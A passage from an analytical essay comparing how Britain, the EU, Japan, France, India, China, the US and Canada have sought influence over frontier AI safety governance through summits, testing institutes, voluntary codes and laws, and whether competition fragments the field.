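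The market doesn't explain what governments have done as well. Brazil, Peru and Kazakhstan borrowed from the Act even though copying it doesn't help their companies sell AI in Europe. Brazil had already drawn on the GDPR for its privacy law, so its legislators may be used to starting from European texts. In that case the EU benefited from a reputation for lawmaking that it had before it took an interest in AI.

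A large market alone also isn't enough to give a state influence. China has one, and its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. American developers haven't adopted those rules worldwide, mainly because they don't offer their leading chatbots in China. The EU has both an open market and a strict law. Any strict law there would probably have had much the same effect on companies, whether or not the EU had presented it as leadership.

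Canada is a useful comparison for Britain because it also belongs to the Five Eyes alliance and has good researchers, including Bengio in Montreal. Yet CEPA reported that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, which suggests that good researchers and American trust are not enough to secure early access to new models. Money is a likely reason. Canada launched its AI institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, while AISI's budget is now roughly $80 million a year. Another possible reason is that Britain is home to Google DeepMind, while Canada has no developer of that standing.

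Britain's influence over frontier AI clearly grew between 2022 and 2024, though its research base and alliances changed little. The summit and AISI are the obvious explanations, but governments everywhere also suddenly wanted advice after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A British offer to test models might have attracted little interest in 2021.

Singapore's standing as a hub helps explain its meetings. RSIS counts more than 70 data centres and 25 undersea cables there, and notes that Amazon is investing S$12 billion and Huawei has had an AI laboratory there since 2019. Researchers from both the United States and China can visit without anyone at home finding it odd. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, has a reputation for neutrality but no comparable record in testing AI.

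A hub doesn't necessarily produce rules that its neighbours copy. Google, Meta and Microsoft have research centres in Ireland, but no group of countries has based its guidance on an Irish AI framework. Ireland makes most of its digital rules through the EU, so it had less reason to write one. Still, the ASEAN guide is better evidence than Singapore's meetings that the country's work on AI mattered.

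### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and used the position to launch the Hiroshima AI Process. The process produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida pledged to lead in forming global rules on generative AI, according to Nordot (2024).

The Hiroshima AI Process has a "Friends Group" of supporters that began in 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and had 66 by March 2026. Joining requires very little of them. Only 34 members attended that month's meeting in Tokyo, and nine of those, including Japan, sent ministers, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

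The code has had more effect through a reporting scheme that the OECD runs at the G7's request. Organisations publish answers about how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, after the OECD simplified the form. These reports show that companies will describe their practices in a common format, but not that they have changed those practices.

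Japan's process also survived a change of chair. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that the Canadian summit in June 2025 had mostly ignored AI governance in favour of growth and adoption. France had also dropped most of Britain's agenda four months earlier. But by the time of the Canadian summit, Japan had a separate group of supporters and the OECD's staff to carry on the work.

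Japan's record shows that a state can win a wide following through a group it already belongs to, without a testing institute as large as AISI. Launching a code about safety was still a form of safety leadership, so Japan's record doesn't show that such leadership is useless. Japan is also a major donor and trading partner in Southeast Asia, which may be partly why Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Indonesia sent ministers.

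### France and India as hosts

France and India set the agendas of their summits, as Britain had, but chose a different subject. More governments supported their declarations than supported Britain's, though Britain had deliberately invited fewer.

Both hosts also wanted investment. At the time of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. In New Delhi, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each pledged at least $100 billion, largely for data centres. It is hard to know how much of this investment the summits caused, since companies often time their announcements to please the government. Reliance and Adani would presumably have built in India without the summit.

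Britain's agenda lasted into the next summit, in Seoul, which Britain co-chaired. The French agenda also lasted into the next summit, whose host, India, had co-hosted the one in Paris. Each agenda survived for as long as one of its original hosts was helping to run the meetings, which suggests that Britain's control over the programme came mostly from hosting rather than from a reputation for safety.

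Four summits are too few to show whether these states would have had the influence anyway. Britain's expertise might have helped it persuade the US and China to sign a warning about catastrophic harm. The text both countries accepted in New Delhi was much vaguer.

Safety then returned to the agenda without a British summit. At the United Nations in September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries, including Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, called for control of frontier AI. They wanted mandatory safety tests, shared reporting of incidents and perhaps a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) noted that the US and China were not among them.

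Macron, whose own summit had largely left safety out, told the UN that week that "we must build the capacity to audit these models" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Ten weeks later, Burnham set out the Manchester Compact, which had similar ideas about incidents and independent checks. He had promised at the same UN meeting to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency, so he wasn't simply following the others. More likely, they were all reacting to the year's AI incidents.

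### China's new organisation

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and many African and Asian countries.

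The agreement lists safe AI among its aims, but China's offer is mostly about development and a say for poorer countries. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, in a speech quoted by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remark is weak evidence of China's influence, because he was a guest at the event and Xinhua is China's state news agency.

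WAICO suggests that a great power can recruit members for an AI organisation without first becoming known for AI safety. It doesn't yet show that those members will adopt anything China proposes. Russia, Belarus and Cuba would probably have joined almost any organisation that China founded.

Other members also work with Japan or borrow from the EU. Indonesia and Laos signed in Shanghai four months after sending ministers to Japan's meeting in Tokyo. Brazil attended the Tokyo meeting as an observer, and its legislators are considering a bill based partly on the EU's Act. Kazakhstan has copied some of the EU's bans, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. These governments seem to take what is useful from each side, so counting the members of any one group is a poor way to judge whose lead they follow.

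### The United States, with a small testing centre

The US government has made little claim to lead on AI safety since President Trump returned to office, but it has more control than Britain over early access to American models. NIST, an American technical agency, had already influenced practice abroad through the spread of its framework, without much diplomacy.

The American testing centre at NIST is weak. It began as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the centre hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. It has stopped publishing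 its findings.

Yet in June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*). The White House could also make AISI wait for new models, as it did that September. AISI had more money and a better record of publishing results, but for early access it mattered more that the companies were American.

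This comparison is less helpful for judging whether other governments follow a state's methods. They can't adopt a method they haven't seen, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it, while AISI's software is free for anyone to use. The US also has so many of the leading developers that no middle power could copy its approach.

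### Canada before and after its bill

Comparing one country at different times avoids some of these problems, because its size and alliances stay roughly the same. Canada's early start on AI policy, for example, did not give it a lasting lead. It published a national AI strategy in 2017, before almost any other country, and then led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI with France. The partnership had 15 founding members in 2020, but Roberts and colleagues found that it had made little progress towards meaningful agreements. It later merged with the OECD's work on AI.

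Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 for procedural reasons, not because the government had decided against regulating AI. The lapse is a fairly good test of whether Canada's influence depended on leading by law, because Canada lost its main attempt to do so but kept its researchers and allies.

Canada's standing doesn't seem to have suffered much. It stayed in the network of AI institutes and chaired the G7 that year. In the autumn of 2026 it was still convening other governments on AI safety and working with AISI. The bill had probably added little to Canada's influence, which supports the view that research and alliances matter more.

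But the bill had never been in force, so other governments had no Canadian results to learn from. Trump also took office the month the bill lapsed, and Canada got a new prime minister soon afterwards. Either change could have hidden a loss of influence. We also can't infer from a failed bill what would happen if Britain closed AISI, which other governments already use.

### Does competing to lead split the field?

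Roberts and colleagues describe international work on AI as a "weak regime complex", meaning many institutions with some links between them but little coordination. They see harm when several bodies work separately on the same problem, as has happened with principles for AI. Separate work on unrelated problems is less of a concern. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons, for instance, have little need to consult engineers writing standards for office software. Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the existing institutions and the links between them, because they doubt that governments will agree on a powerful new one.

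The field has become more crowded since 2024. WAICO, Japan's Friends Group, the network of AI institutes, the UN and the summits can all now claim some role in AI safety. A small government has to decide which meetings to attend, and a developer may face different tests for the same danger.

The reply is that states competing for prestige and contracts will do safety work they would otherwise leave to others. Even duplicated work can be worthwhile. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a second testing programme cost 8 and added only 1 to each state's safety. Across ten states that is a gain of 10, so if prestige persuades one of them to run the programme, the ten together come out 2 ahead. If incompatible tests then cost companies and regulators more than 2, the programme does more harm than good.

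Separate tests can also catch different problems. CAISSI and the company Scale AI have developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need their own unseen tests because models "overfit" to widely shared ones. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells testing services, but he is right. A model trained to pass a public British test could still fail a private American one.

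The reply works much better for competition in testing than for competition between diplomatic forums. A second summit doesn't find flaws that the first one missed, and the Paris and New Delhi hosts attracted more signatures while dropping most of the safety agenda. Rivalry also hasn't persuaded the US government to fund its testing centre properly.

Governments can reduce some of the duplication without giving up their own schemes. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares Hiroshima reporting with the EU's rules and finds them complementary. Salesforce, an American software company that exhibited at the Tokyo meeting, believes the reports reduce fragmentation (*HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*). Common reports would save companies some paperwork but wouldn't bring American and Chinese government testers together.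 China is outside the network of AI institutes and the United States is outside WAICO, so if one side's testers found a dangerous flaw that both countries' models shared, neither body would give them a way to warn the other side.
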